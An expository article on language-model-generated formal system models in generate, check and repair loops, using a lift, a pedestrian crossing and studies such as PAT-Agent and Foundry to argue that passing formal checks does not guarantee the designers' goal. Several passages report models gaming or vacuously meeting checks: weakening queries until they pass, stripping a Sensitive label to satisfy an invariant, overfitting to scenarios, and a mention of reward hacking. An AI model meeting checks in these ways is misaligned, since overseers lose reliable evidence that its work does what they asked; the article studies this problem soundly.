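# Whether Formally Checked Constraints Make LLM-Generated System Models Pursue the Intended Goal

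## How language models generate system models and how these are checked

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to establish that a system meets stated requirements in every case, including those nobody thought to test. Hardware makers and protocol designers have used it for decades, but it remains a specialty because someone must first describe the system in a formal language, and few engineers write such languages fluently. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now produce these descriptions from ordinary prose. Their drafts often contain errors, so researchers add a tool that checks each draft against a list of requirements and rejects those that fail. Each draft that passes comes with a proof that it meets the listed requirements, but those requirements may not capture everything the system is meant to do.

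### System models and constraints

A system model is a formal description of how a system behaves. The simplest kind is a state machine, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a set of transitions between states, each labelled with the event that triggers it. For example, a model of a lift might have three states: Idle (stationary with the door shut), Moving (travelling with the door shut), and Open (stationary with the door open).

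```
start: Idle
Idle   --call-->    Moving
Moving --arrive-->  Idle
Idle   --open-->    Open
Open   --close-->   Idle
```

Larger system models add variables, clocks, or several machines that run side by side. A program with a contract for each of its operations also counts as a system model. All of these models deliberately omit details. *Accessible Smart Contracts Verification* (Corazza, Gavran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a banking application, where the system model records how funds change owners and leaves out most of the rest of the software.

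A constraint is a requirement, written in a formal language, that a system model either meets or violates. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "if the lift is moving, the door is shut". A precondition and postcondition together form a contract for a single operation: if the precondition holds before the operation runs, the postcondition must hold afterwards. For an operation *close*, the precondition might be that the door is open and the doorway is clear, and the postcondition that the door is shut.

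Other constraints concern whole runs of the system. A safety property forbids something ("the lift never moves with its door open"), and a liveness property requires something to happen eventually ("after every call, the door eventually opens"). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who coined both terms, defines them in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019). A behavior is an infinite sequence of states, and a system that halts repeats its last state forever. A property is a safety property if every behavior that violates it does so within some finite opening stretch. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can continue in some way that satisfies it. No finite observation can therefore refute a liveness property, since the door might still open later. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property. The newsletter Computer Things, for example, classifies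 "respond within 100ms" as safety, because a failure can be observed once 100 milliseconds have passed.

A lift that never leaves Idle meets the safety property, so designers also require liveness. Lamport cites a theorem by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider that any property of behaviors is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. But a property in this sense is a yes-or-no condition on a single run. "Passengers wait as little as possible" does not have that form, because it compares one lift with other possible lifts.

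### Kinds of checker

A model checker is a program that explores the states of a system model and decides whether a property holds. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's *Turing Lecture* traces the method to papers of 1981 and stresses its second use, which is to return a counterexample when the property fails, a concrete run that exposes the fault. For the lift above, a model checker would confirm the safety property and refute the liveness property with a run that repeats *call, arrive* forever, so that the lift moves between floors but never lets anybody out. Clarke's *Model Checking* notes that the method needs a finite number of states, or a finite abstraction of an infinite system. The main practical limit is "state explosion", the rapid growth in the number of joint states as components are added. Ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states.

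A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays or strings of bits and looks for values that make it true. To check an operation's contract, a tool uses the solver to search for values where the precondition holds before the operation runs and the postcondition fails afterwards. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the operation meets its contract on every input the formula covers. Any values it finds are a counterexample. On hard formulas, the solver may stop without an answer.

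With a proof assistant, a person or a language model writes the proof and the tool checks each step. A program verifier such as Dafny automates more of the work. It turns a program and its contracts into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver cannot prove a formula.

Checks also differ in how much they cover. A full check covers every behavior of the system model. A bounded check covers only runs up to a certain number of steps, or systems up to a certain size, so it misses faults that appear only in longer runs or larger systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) describes two kinds of tools for TLA+, Lamport's language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. The model checker TLC examines every reachable state of a finite version of the system, while the proof system TLAPS supports machine-checked deduction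 about systems with infinitely many states. A protocol that passes TLC with three servers is therefore proved only for three servers and may still fail with four.

### The generate, check and repair loop

Most tools that join a language model to a checker run some version of the following cycle.

1. A person describes in plain language what the system should do, and states the constraints, either formally or in words that the tool translates.
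2. The language model writes a candidate, meaning a system model that nobody has accepted yet.
3. A parser rejects the candidate if it breaks the rules of the formal language. Otherwise the checker tests it against each constraint.
4. If a constraint fails, the checker returns a counterexample.
5. The tool puts the failed candidate and the counterexample into a new prompt, the language model writes a new candidate, and the cycle resumes at step 3.
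6. The loop stops when a candidate passes everything, or when it has used up its allowance of attempts.

Suppose the lift above was the first candidate. The endless *call, arrive* run is returned to the language model, which might revise the design so that the lift goes from Moving to Open on arrival. Every call now ends with an open door, provided that a moving lift always arrives. The checker does not assume this by default, so somebody has to write it down as an assumption. The constraints and such assumptions together make up the specification.

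The repair step can be very simple. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), the repair prompt consists of the error message and the request "Please fix the specification while keeping the same logic." *ModelWisdom* (2026), a toolkit for TLA+, offers either a single repair that the user reviews or automatic repairs that repeat until the errors are gone or a preset limit is reached. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) applies the loop to software that executes blockchain programs. The language model only translates source code into input for the SMT solver Z3, and the tool sends type errors, solver crashes and counterexamples back to the model. Corazza and colleagues restrict the language model further. An ordinary program first converts a smart contract's code into a skeleton, the language model fills in the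 gaps, and the loop compares the result with input-output examples from the user. This comparison is a form of testing, so passing it is weaker evidence than a proof.

First drafts usually need repair. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on writing TLA+ system models from written descriptions, with one attempt each and no feedback. The most successful was Claude Opus 4.5, whose candidates parsed 87% of the time and passed the model checker 16% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the prompt omitted the names the checker expected for constants and properties. When the researchers supplied those names, the pass rate rose to 26%, but most of the drafts that parsed still failed.

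*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) narrowed 1,193 search results to 34 peer-reviewed papers from 2022 to April 2026. Twelve of them use an iterative or repair-based loop. Only seven have a language model write system models for a model checker, so the field is small, though the loop is already a standard part of it. Across the papers, language models handle syntax well but often miss the intended meaning, and some studies checked only whether the output parsed or compiled. The papers mostly tested older language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and only one tested GPT-5, so the reported success rates probably understate by a wide margin what the language models of late 2026 can do. Better drafts need fewer rounds of repair, but the loop still checks the same things.

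### PAT-Agent

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PAT-Agent*, built a loop around an existing model checker, the Process Analysis Toolkit or PAT, and they state its task with unusual precision. The user supplies a plain-language description $N$ and a finite set of requirements

$$Q = \{(\varphi_1, o_1), \dots, (\varphi_m, o_m)\},$$

where each $\varphi_i$ is a property and $o_i$ is the verdict that the user expects from PAT, either VALID or INVALID. Writing $V(M, \varphi)$ for PAT's verdict on property $\varphi$ in system model $M$, the task is to construct from $N$ a system model $M^*$ such that

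$$V(M^*, \varphi) = o \quad \text{for every } (\varphi, o) \in Q.$$

A user can forbid a behavior by describing it as a property and expecting the verdict INVALID. For example, to keep a car from driving off without its owner, the user enters the property "the car can reach a state in which it drives and the owner is not inside" and expects INVALID. The description $N$ guides the drafting, but it does not occur in the condition, so the loop never tests a candidate against it.

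OpenAI's o3-mini extracts constants, variables and actions from the description, along with the conditions under which each action may occur, and writes a line-by-line plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns the plan into PAT's input language, and PAT checks every property. If any verdict differs from the expected one, the tool sends the trace back for repair, at most five times. If a mismatch remains after the fifth repair, the user receives the latest candidate system model and the unresolved trace.

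The running example is a car system with four interacting parts (driver, key, door and motor) and three requirements: the system must never deadlock, meaning reach a state with no possible next step; nobody must be able to lock the key inside; and the car must not drive without the owner in it. The first candidate model met the first two requirements but failed the third. In PAT's trace, the owner picks up the key, gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and then the car drives away. To locate the fault, PAT-Agent ranks the actions in a trace, treating those that come late or occur often as more suspect. Here, `start_driving` comes last. The standard guidance after a safety failure is to tighten the conditions on the suspect action, in this case by requiring a driver in the seat. After a liveness failure, the guidance is to loosen them.

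Zuo and colleagues ran the tool on 40 systems with 133 properties in all, most of them from PAT's own library of examples.

| Repair rounds completed | Systems meeting all their requirements | Individual properties with the expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 87% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Language models that wrote the system model directly, with no plan and no repairs, fully succeeded on 37.5% to 52.5% of the systems. With repairs but no plan, 60% fully succeeded, so feedback from the checker was not enough to correct every bad draft. The median system took 4.34 minutes. In a user study with 20 participants, most new to PAT, half used PAT-Agent and half used any other tools they liked, including other language models. The PAT-Agent group's system models produced the correct result on 97% of the researchers' reference properties, compared with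 66% for the other group.

These are good results for a drafting tool. However, the loop repairs each candidate against the same properties used to score it, so the 100% shows that the loop converges within five rounds on systems that average a little over three properties each. It does not measure the quality of the 40 system models in any other respect.

### From a passed check to the designers' goal

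People who rely on such a loop want more than a passed check. The inference they need runs as follows.

1. The checker is right: whatever it accepts does meet the constraints.
2. The candidate meets the constraints in substance, and not vacuously.
3. Every system model that meets the constraints performs well.
4. The system model matches the real system.

Therefore the real system does what its designers want.

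Premise 1 is the strongest. Checkers are conventional programs that implement published algorithms, and some have been used for decades. An engineer can replay a counterexample step by step to confirm it, and some SMT solvers print proofs that a second program can verify. Checkers do have bugs, and a bounded check supports the premise only within its bounds. But the unreliability of language models does not weaken the premise, because the verdict on a candidate does not depend on who or what wrote it. The other three premises are doubtful. Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who connected Claude to the model checker UPPAAL in *UPPAAi*, warn of a problem with each: vacuous properties, queries that a language model weakens until they pass, and wrong abstractions of the system.

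Vacuous satisfaction means meeting a constraint only because the situation it covers never arises. If the lift has no *call* transition, "after every call, the door eventually opens" holds because no call ever comes. This happens in practice. The three strongest language models that Bisharat and colleagues tested produced 30 passing candidates. Nine of these never left their initial state, although the reference versions all did. Another nine passed on a constraint that only specified the type of value each variable holds, which leaves 12 that passed in any useful sense. The benchmark makes the second kind of pass easy because it fixes the names of the properties but lets the language model write their content.

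The argument depends most on premise 3, because the loop stops at the first candidate that passes and cannot distinguish a good one from a poor one. In PAT-Agent's car example, a model whose `start_driving` action is permanently disabled would meet all three requirements, even though the car could never be driven. The car cannot drive without its owner, it does not deadlock so long as the doors still open and close, and the rule about the key is no harder to meet than before. The tool's advice after a safety failure is to tighten the conditions on an action, which pushes candidates toward this kind of model.

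Premise 4 concerns whether the system model matches the system it describes, which no check of the model alone can establish. To test this, Corazza and colleagues replay runs of the system model against the smart contract's actual code and look for mismatches. This can expose a difference but cannot prove that there is none.

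## When meeting the constraints guarantees the goal

Premise 3, that every system model meeting the constraints performs well, is true of some constraint sets and false of others. Let $C$ be the constraint set and $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ the set of all system models that meet every constraint in it. Let the objective $J(m)$ measure how well a system model $m$ does what its designers want, and let $t$ be the lowest level they would accept. Then $C$ is sufficient when

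$$\mathrm{Sat}(C) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sat}(C) \subseteq \{m : J(m) \ge t\}.$$

In words, at least one system model meets the constraints, and every one that does is acceptable. The second half means that the lowest $J$ in $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$, the worst case, is at least $t$. (If an infinite set has no lowest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place.) The first half is needed because the empty set is a subset of every set, so contradictory constraints would otherwise count as sufficient. If $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ also contains system models that the designers would reject, the task is underspecified.

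Whether meeting the constraints guarantees the goal depends on the constraints the designers wrote and the goal they want, not on the language model or the checker. A more capable language model therefore cannot make an insufficient set of constraints sufficient.

Designers who can only sort system models into acceptable and unacceptable can still define $J$ as 1 for acceptable models and 0 for unacceptable ones, with $t = 1$. Asking for an acceptable level instead of the best possible one follows the economist Herbert Simon, who called this "satisficing". *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) quotes his 1955 remark that a player "needs only to look for a 'good' move".

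### A pedestrian crossing

Consider a crossing with one light for pedestrians and one for vehicles, at a busy hour when both sides always have a queue. Let $J$ be the long-run number of pedestrians or vehicles that cross per hour, whichever is smaller, so that a design must serve both sides to do well. In this made-up example, nobody sets off during the first 4 seconds of a green light because the crossing is still clearing. After that, one pedestrian sets off every second and one vehicle every two seconds. The designers will accept any design with $J \ge 500$.

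An engineer would probably start with the safety constraint that the two lights are never green together. A crossing with both lights permanently red meets this constraint, with $J = 0$. The natural next step is to add a liveness property, that every request eventually gets a green light. This excludes permanent red but still allows a design that gives vehicles an hour of green and then gives pedestrians ten seconds, in which six of them set off. So the engineer adds a deadline that prevents either light from staying red for more than 60 seconds. A design that swaps the lights every second meets all three constraints, but every green ends before anybody sets off, so $J$ is 0 again.

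A minimum length for each green, say $g$ seconds, closes this gap. Vehicles are the slower side, so the worst design still permitted gives them $g$ seconds of green followed by 60 seconds of red. In each cycle of $g + 60$ seconds, $(g-4)/2$ vehicles cross. For $g$ of at least 4, the lowest possible $J$ is therefore

$$\frac{3600}{g+60} \cdot \frac{g-4}{2} = \frac{1800\,(g-4)}{g+60}.$$

With $g = 20$ this comes to 360, which is too low. With $g = 30$ it comes to 520, so the constraint set is sufficient. Under the stated assumptions, any system model that passes the check lets at least 520 pedestrians and 520 vehicles cross per hour, even though no constraint specifies either rate.

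### Too weak and too strong

Longer minimum greens raise the worst case further, at a price. All the constraint sets below include "never both green".

| Further constraints | Lowest $J$ | Highest $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | just under 1,200 |
| Red at most 60 s | 0 | 1,096 |
| Red at most 60 s, green at least 20 s | 360 | 1,096 |
| Red at most 60 s, green at least 30 s | 520 | 1,096 |
| Red at most 60 s, green at least 40 s | 648 | 1,008 |
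| Red at most 60 s, green at least 60 s | 840 | 840 |
| Red at most 30 s, green at least 40 s | no design | no design |

The best design under the 60-second limit gives pedestrians 32 seconds of green and vehicles 60. A minimum green of 40 seconds rules out that design. A minimum of 60 allows only one timing, which guarantees 840 crossings an hour on each side but excludes every better design. The last row is empty because one side's light must be red for at least as long as the other side's is green.

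In general, adding a constraint can only remove members from $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$, so as long as any remain, the lowest $J$ cannot fall and the highest cannot rise. Planners who use mathematical optimization know the second effect well. In AMPL's *Diet lecture*, the cheapest menu that supplies at least 700% of each vitamin costs $88.20. Requiring exactly 700% makes the menu more varied but raises the lowest cost to $89.99.

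A constraint is necessary if every acceptable system model meets it. "Every request eventually gets a green light" is necessary here, since a side that stops getting green lights has a long-run rate of zero, but it is far from sufficient. The 60-second limit is not necessary, because a design with 60 seconds for pedestrians and 120 for vehicles breaks it and reaches $J = 1{,}120$, more than any design that obeys it. So "never both green, red at most 60 seconds" is both too weak, because it admits lights that swap every second, and too strong, because it excludes this better design. Engineers who find one of these faults in a constraint set can't rule out the other.

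The two faults also differ in how easily they are noticed. If the constraints are too strong, good candidates fail and the checker returns counterexamples, which somebody may look at. If they are too weak, a bad candidate passes and the loop stops with no counterexample to examine.

### The worst case and the usual case

Someone might object that no language model asked for a pedestrian crossing would make both lights permanently red. That is probably right, and it explains why many insufficient constraint sets cause no trouble in practice. The objection replaces the worst case over $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ with an average over what a given language model tends to write. Let $q(m)$ be the probability that a single draft is the system model $m$. If the drafts are independent and the loop accepts the first one that passes, the average result is

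$$\frac{\sum_{m \in \mathrm{Sat}(C)} q(m)\,J(m)}{\sum_{m \in \mathrm{Sat}(C)} q(m)}.$$

Unlike the worst case, the average $J$ of the designs that pass can fall when a constraint is added. Suppose a language model gives pedestrians 32 seconds and vehicles 60 in nine drafts out of ten, and gives pedestrians 60 and vehicles 40 in the tenth. With a minimum green of 20 seconds, both designs pass and the average is about 1,051. If the engineer raises the minimum to 40 seconds, the guaranteed level rises from 360 to 648, but only the second design passes, so the average drops to 648.

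Whether that is a good trade depends on what the crossing is for and how much is known about $q$. A proof can settle the worst case permanently, but estimating the average requires sampling drafts and judging them, and the estimate holds only for one language model, one prompt and one way of repairing failures. PAT-Agent's repair advice changes $q$, for example. Training a language model to pass the check also changes $q$, and it raises the separate problem of reward hackability.

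Language models can also make the same mistake about what a request means, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they have understood the task. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from a central one called the controller. The request could mean duplicating the file on the remote computer, which was the intended meaning, or copying it between the controller and the remote computer in either direction. All six models wrote only programs that copy from the controller to the remote computer, possibly because Ansible's copy command does this by default. A constraint that allows all three meanings would have accepted these programs, and a user who relied on the models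 to choose the intended meaning would have got the wrong program from all six.

### Writing the objective as the constraint

If the designers want $J(m) \ge t$, they can make that the constraint, and then every system model that passes is acceptable by definition. For the crossing, the constraint would be "at least 500 pedestrians and at least 500 vehicles cross per hour". Unlike "as many as possible", this is a condition on a single design, so a tool could check it, given the assumptions about queues and reaction times.

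However, if the engineer drops the other constraints as redundant, the checker would accept a crossing where both lights are permanently green. By the formula, 3,600 pedestrians and 1,800 vehicles cross per hour, so $J$ is 1,800, which is 50% more than the best design that keeps pedestrians and vehicles apart can reach. The formula counts crossings but not collisions, so it was a fair measure of what the designers wanted only among designs that already met "never both green".

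The trouble is that a checker needs a written formula, $\hat{J}$, and the designers care about $J$. The condition that now has to hold is

$$\{m : \hat{J}(m) \ge t\} \subseteq \{m : J(m) \ge t\},$$

which is the sufficiency condition again, with one large constraint in place of several small ones. The move is still worth making when the objective is easier to write down than the behavior that achieves it. An engineer who wants a network to deliver every message within 10 milliseconds should write exactly that. But nobody has a formula for "a crossing that the neighborhood is happy with". Keeping the hard constraints and ranking whatever passes by a score doesn't avoid the difficulty either, since the score is also a written formula.

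### Why no algorithm can certify the match

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, states that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the designers' intent, because the intent is informal and the specification is formal. The same obstacle applies to checking the constraints, or $\hat{J}$, against what the designers meant. It differs from undecidability, which concerns formal questions that no program can answer in every case, and it arises even for a crossing with four states. A tool can only prove a match between two things that are both stated formally. If somebody writes the intent down formally, the tool can show that the two texts agree, but the question then becomes whether the new text matches the intent.

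A language model can assess whether a formal constraint matches a plain-language request. Its assessment may be very good, but it is a judgment like a reviewer's rather than a proof, and the request itself may omit something the designers want.

People also misjudge whether constraints guarantee the goal. Lahiri discusses a task from a published collection: return the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny contract with two postconditions: every element of the result must occur in both arrays, and no element may occur twice. The human reviewers gave this contract their highest grade, "strong". But for the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], both [4] and [4, 5] satisfy it, because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the shared elements. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, like the crossing that is always red. Changing one symbol, from "implies"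 to "if and only if", fixes the contract. Another contract with the same grade was for a program that should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It only requires a number at least as large as every difference, so a program could return one that is far too big.

Lahiri found these gaps with a partial substitute for the impossible check. The method takes examples of inputs with their correct outputs, confirms that the contract accepts them, then alters the outputs and measures the fraction that the contract rejects. The shared-elements contract scored 0.6. Across the 64 contracts that the tool could handle, the scores mostly agreed with the human grades. But the examples are also formal texts, and some were wrong. In one, for instance, a copying error had made 25 the cube of 5. The method can expose weak contracts, but it checks them against the intent at only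 a few points, so a high score doesn't establish that a contract is sufficient.

Councilman and colleagues put the same situation in terms of sets. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be all the programs in some language. The user's intent is a set $\mathcal{U} \subset \mathcal{T}$, made up of every program that the user would be content with, and a program is correct if and only if it belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. No tool can test membership directly, since only the user knows the intent, and the user in their setting cannot read the language. A formal specification $s$ picks out another set, $[\![s]\!]$, the programs that satisfy it, and here a tool can test membership. If $s$ captures a good description of the task, they expect that

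$$[\![s]\!] \supseteq \mathcal{U}.$$

This inclusion makes the specification necessary, since every program the user would want passes the check. Premise 3 requires the reverse inclusion, with $[\![s]\!]$ inside $\mathcal{U}$, so that every program that passes is one the user would want. Both inclusions hold only if the two sets are equal. Councilman and colleagues do not expect equality, because users leave out details. For example, "Create a file at /some/path" omits the file's contents, owner and permissions.

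When a program $p$ passes the check against $s$, the choices it made where $s$ left them open, written $p \setminus s$, remain unchecked. Suppose that a user wants a copy of a code repository, which requires the program git. Some of the language models' programs install git first, and others assume that it is already there. Both kinds work on a computer that has git, but only the first works on one that doesn't, and a user who cannot grant administrator rights may not be able to run it. The paper's tool, Astrogator, can list such choices for the user to accept or refuse, which is less work than judging the whole program. The evaluation skipped this step and accepted every program in $[\![s]\!]$, so it tests the check against $s$ and not the user's final decision.

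### Stepwise refinement

Computer scientists faced the same question long before language models wrote programs, because a client who gives a programmer a specification must also accept whatever program comes back. Morgan's textbook *Programming from Specifications* (first published in 1990) treats a specification as a contract between the two. The client wants a program that does more in more situations, while the programmer wants as much freedom as possible. Morgan says that $\text{prog}_2$ *refines* $\text{prog}_1$, written $\text{prog}_1 \sqsubseteq \text{prog}_2$, if $\text{prog}_2$ is better for the client than $\text{prog}_1$.

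A specification in this notation has a precondition, a postcondition and a frame, which is the list of variables that the program may change. "Set $y$ to a square root of $x$" is an example, with the precondition that $x$ lies within some non-negative range. The client gains if the postcondition becomes stronger, for instance by also requiring that $y$ is not negative. The client also gains if the precondition becomes weaker, so that the program must work for more values of $x$. The programmer proceeds through a chain of such steps,

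$$\text{specification} \sqsubseteq \text{mixed}_1 \sqsubseteq \cdots \sqsubseteq \text{mixed}_n \sqsubseteq \text{code},$$

where the intermediate stages mix specification and executable code. Because each stage refines the one before it, the code refines the original specification.

In the terms used for the crossing, each step can only shrink the set of permitted programs. If the first specification is sufficient, everything derived from it by correct steps is acceptable. If it isn't, correct steps can still lead to a program the client finds unacceptable. Following the rules proves that the code refines the specification, but the client must make sure beforehand that *any* program refining it would be acceptable.

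Adding a constraint to a specification narrows the set of candidates that can pass, but adding a precondition, such as an assumption about the environment, widens it because candidates have fewer situations to handle. For example, assuming that pedestrians always cross within five seconds makes the check easier to pass and may reduce the lowest $J$ among passing candidates.

Morgan leaves choices open on purpose. A square root may be positive or negative, and a program should not do extra work to fix the sign when the client has no use for it. A sufficient constraint set may therefore have many members. With a minimum green of 30 seconds, the crossing still permits countless timings, all of them good enough. Open choices are harmful only if they can take $J$ below $t$.

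Morgan calls the weakest specification **abort**. It requires nothing, so every program refines it. The strongest is **magic**, which no code can satisfy because it requires making a false statement true. Magic corresponds to an empty $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$, like the crossing with greens of at least 40 seconds and reds of at most 30. Morgan does not require a check for such impossible specifications at every step, because they lead to no code: "They lose time, but not human life." An empty $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ likewise uses up the attempts allowed in a generate, check and repair loop, which is harmless as long as nobody then loosens a constraint just to get a model accepted.

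The frame can rule out failures that pre- and postconditions easily miss. When Councilman and colleagues asked for a program to lock a user's password, one candidate edited the system's password file directly. This locked the password but also changed the rules for when the user must reset it, which nobody had asked for. A frame that allowed only the lock to change would have excluded this candidate. A frame doesn't help with qualities that the specification leaves out, such as speed. In Morgan's case study on finding the winner of a majority vote, the first attempt produces code whose running time grows with the square of the input size, and the second produces faster code.

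Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, explain why the condition has to cover every permitted program. They describe a contract between "our" agent, whose goals matter, and another agent who makes some of the choices. A contract $S'$ refines $S$ if, from every starting state, our agent can use $S'$ to bring about every condition that $S$ could bring about. Suppose that $x$ is 0 and the other agent may add either 1 or 2. Our agent can then be certain only of conditions that hold in both cases, such as $x > 0$, and cannot count on $x = 2$. The other agent may just have different priorities and need not be hostile, but they argue that anyone who wants certainty has to treat its choices as if an opponent made them. They analyze contracts as games between an angel and a demon.

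A language model in a generate, check and repair loop plays the role of this other agent. Worst-case reasoning does not assume that the model wants to do harm. Back and von Wright note that a fully deterministic computer system can still appear to choose freely, because the people who deal with it cannot see the information that determines its choices. The designers of the crossing cannot see why a draft gives vehicles 40 seconds instead of 60, but they do not need to know if the guarantee holds for either choice. If a high probability of success is enough for them, they can stop treating the model as a demon and study $q$ instead.

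### Goals as sets of constraints

In "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964), Simon doubts that goals and constraints are as different as the discussion so far assumes. He argues that an acceptable course of action must satisfy a whole set of requirements, and that singling out one of them as the goal is rather arbitrary. His example is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest menu that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Low cost appears to be the goal and nutrition the constraint, but a household could just as well fix its budget and look for the most nutritious menu. Simon prefers to call the whole set of requirements the goal.

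If Simon is right, premise 3 is true by definition for the complete set of requirements, since an acceptable action is one that meets them all. But a checker works only with the requirements that somebody has written in a formal language, and these are seldom the complete set. The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* warns that a menu chosen to meet every nutritional requirement, without regard for taste or variety, may not be palatable. Taste and variety are also requirements for the person eating the menu, but the written set omits them. On Simon's view, then, a written constraint set is sufficient if every action that meets it also meets the unwritten requirements. This version of the condition does not need a scale $J$, so it is easier to apply where designers can recognize a bad design but cannot rate a good one.

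Simon's account of firms has a similar gap. He argues that profit enters most of a company's decisions only indirectly. A production department may work to limits on cost, stock and delivery times, and its staff can meet them all without thinking about profit. Whether the company then makes money depends on how well someone chose the limits.

He also separates requirements that guide the search for a course of action from those that test one already found. In PAT-Agent, the user's plain-language description guides the search, and the formal properties test the result. How the search is done matters little if the properties allow only a few system models, but if they allow thousands, the description and the language model's tendencies largely determine which one the user gets. A manager can reject an absurd proposal that meets every written rule, for reasons nobody thought to include, whereas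 a model checker accepts any system model that satisfies the properties.

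## Verified system models that miss the goal

A useless candidate model can pass a check that works correctly, even when nobody has trained the language model to exploit the check. This can happen because the constraints leave open a choice the designers care about, because the situation a constraint covers never arises, or because the candidate violates an assumption the check relies on.

### Choices the constraints leave open

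*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) measures how often a language model fills such gaps the way a user would want. The study uses Concept Design, a method of building software from self-contained units called concepts. Rules called reactions connect the concepts: *when* an action occurs in one concept, *where* some condition holds, *then* another action must follow. Cunha's tool, Foundry, gives GPT-5.5 the concepts and an invariant and asks for a design, which is a set of reactions that preserves the invariant. A second language-model agent translates the design into the specification language Alloy. Alloy's analyzer then searches for a counterexample, and any it finds goes back to GPT-5.5. This repeats for at most ten rounds.

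Let $I$ be the invariant, and say that the application is *reacting* while it still owes an action that some reaction requires. Writing $\Box$ for "at every step", Foundry checks that

$$\Box(\neg\text{reacting} \rightarrow I) \quad\text{and}\quad \Box(I \rightarrow \neg\text{reacting}).$$

The first condition lets the application break the invariant briefly while it repairs the damage. The second stops it from intervening when nothing is wrong. A reaction can also raise an error, which in effect forbids the action that triggered the reaction.

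In one of Cunha's applications, a message that fails processing moves to a "dead-letter queue", where engineers can retry or debug it later. Users can label messages, including as Sensitive. Dead messages often end up in less protected storage, so the invariant is that no dead message carries the Sensitive label. Without a reaction, the invariant would break if a sensitive message failed or if somebody labeled a dead message Sensitive. Cunha's own design raises an error in the first case and sends the message back for a retry in the second. GPT-5.5, given only the invariant, wrote reactions that remove the label in both cases. This design passes the check, but the sensitive content stays in the queue without its Sensitive label.

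A stronger invariant over the same states would not help, because an invariant constrains each state separately, and a message that has lost its label looks the same as one that never had a label. The error is in how the design changes the state. A frame in Morgan's sense, here a rule that reactions may not change labels, would exclude the design, but someone has to think of that rule first.

The other two applications are a course-management system, where enrolled students must be registered as guests in a forum that has an administrator, and a service that shares encrypted evidence files through single-use links. Cunha ran Foundry three times on each application with only the invariants. All nine runs produced a verified design, seven at the first attempt and two after one repair. For the course system and the evidence links, each run gave a different design, and Cunha judged all six plausible,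 but none of the three for the message queue. Two of those removed the label, and the third forbade both events. Forbidding people to label a dead message only stops the system from recording that the message is sensitive.

The queue result should worry anyone who relies on a language model to fill the gaps sensibly. GPT-5.5 removed the label in two of three runs, so that outcome is not a remote worst case in $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$. Even where every design was plausible, a user who wanted a particular policy could easily have received another.

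### Steering with prompts and scenarios

Cunha then defined four variants of each application, twelve in all, which differ in how the application should respond when something threatens the invariant. For example, labelling a dead message sensitive triggers a retry in one variant of the message queue and a purge in another. Cunha asked how best to convey the intended variant to the language model.

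One method was a plain-language prompt that described the policy and ended with "All other problematic behaviors must be forbidden". The other was a set of scenarios, which are short sequences of actions that the user marks as good or bad. A checker can enforce these. A good scenario must be possible, meaning that the application can go through the listed actions and afterwards settle with no reaction outstanding, and a bad scenario must be impossible. For Cunha's original queue design, two scenarios were enough:

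```
bad:   submit(m), label(m, Sensitive), fail(m)
good:  submit(m), fail(m), label(m, Sensitive), retry(m)
```

The design that removes labels fails on both scenarios. It allows the bad sequence, because the application settles once the label is gone, and rules out the good one, because the next action after labelling must be to remove the label, not to retry. Given these two scenarios, GPT-5.5 produced Cunha's design on the first attempt.

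Cunha ran each variant three times with each method. If any run missed the intended design, Cunha revised the prompt or the scenarios once. The table also includes a third method, in which the language model proposes the scenarios.

| Guidance in addition to the invariant | Variants where all three runs gave the intended design |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 8 of 12 |
| Prompt, after one revision where needed | 11 of 12 |
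| Minimal hand-written scenarios | 10 of 12 |
| Hand-written scenarios, after one revision where needed | 12 of 12 |
| 10 scenarios proposed by GPT-5.5 and classified by the user | 5 of 12 |
| 20 scenarios proposed by GPT-5.5 and classified by the user | 9 of 12 |

The designs often got points wrong that the prompts seemed to settle. Several designs for the evidence links let people revoke an unused link, although the prompt had forbidden everything it did not mention. Adding a sentence that named this case fixed the problem. In another variant, the prompt allowed the system to decrypt files "in any order", but GPT-5.5 still committed to one order, even in one of the runs with more explicit wording.

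Hand-written scenarios failed because the generated designs overfitted to them. In one variant of the queue, labelling a dead message sensitive should send all the other dead messages back for a retry and then purge the sensitive one. Cunha's scenario for this had two dead messages. GPT-5.5 wrote a reaction that retries the other message only when exactly two messages are dead, which satisfies the scenario but not the intended rule. Adding a scenario with three dead messages corrected all three runs. The same overfitting occurred in the course system, where the design let the last administrator leave only if exactly one guest was available as a replacement.

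A scenario covers only one sequence of actions, while a sentence in a prompt can cover a whole class of them, so Cunha had to list the forbidden behaviors one by one, with up to seven bad scenarios for a variant. However, the checker rejects any design that departs from a scenario, which it can't do for a prompt. Scenarios were also easier to revise, since this only meant adding more.

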